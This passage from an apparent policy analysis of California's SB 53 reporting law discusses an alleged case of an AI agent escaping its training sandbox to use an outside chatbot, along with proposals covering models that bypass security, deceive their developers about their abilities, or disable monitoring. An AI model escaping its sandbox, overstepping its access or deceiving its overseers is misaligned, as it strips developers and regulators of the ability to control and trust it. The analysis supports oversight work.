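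IBTimes UK describes Bonta's allegation that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Training is not evaluation either, so the evaluation exclusion would be hard to invoke. But OpenAI still did not have to report the episode, because it involved no deception or injury.

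OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an extensive effort "to understand and address misaligned model activity", including a framework for identifying when agents act in ways that don't match its instructions or goals. If OpenAI can identify such cases for its own purposes, it is harder to argue that misalignment is too vague for a reporting rule.

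### Proposals to change the law

Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53 by telling Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to amend that definition.

In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked for a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger measures to prevent models from circumventing the developer's internal security. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the request came in the last days of the legislative session.

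This proposal would fill a gap. It applies to evaluations, requires no injury, and covers conduct that "could" bypass security as well as successful break-ins. It would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, and probably to Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare files. But as Engadget quotes it, the proposal requires monitoring and does not mention reporting, so a developer could detect every incident without telling the state about any of them. The first part also covers only harm to outsiders' security, so it would not apply to a model that lies to its developer about its abilities.

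Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It is unclear whether either bill changed SB 53's definitions. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, still said that California needs, among other things, to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

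KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They said this would not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond. A voluntary pact would not change what the companies have to report.

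The Office of Emergency Services has a fair point that it doesn't need to hear about every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The police can deal with an employee's stolen laptop. But a reporting rule could cover only cases in which a frontier model enters someone else's systems without permission, or disables or deceives its developer's monitoring, including during tests. Even if all of OpenAI's 80 or so incidents had met that description and occurred in a single year, the company would have sent the Office fewer than two reports a week.
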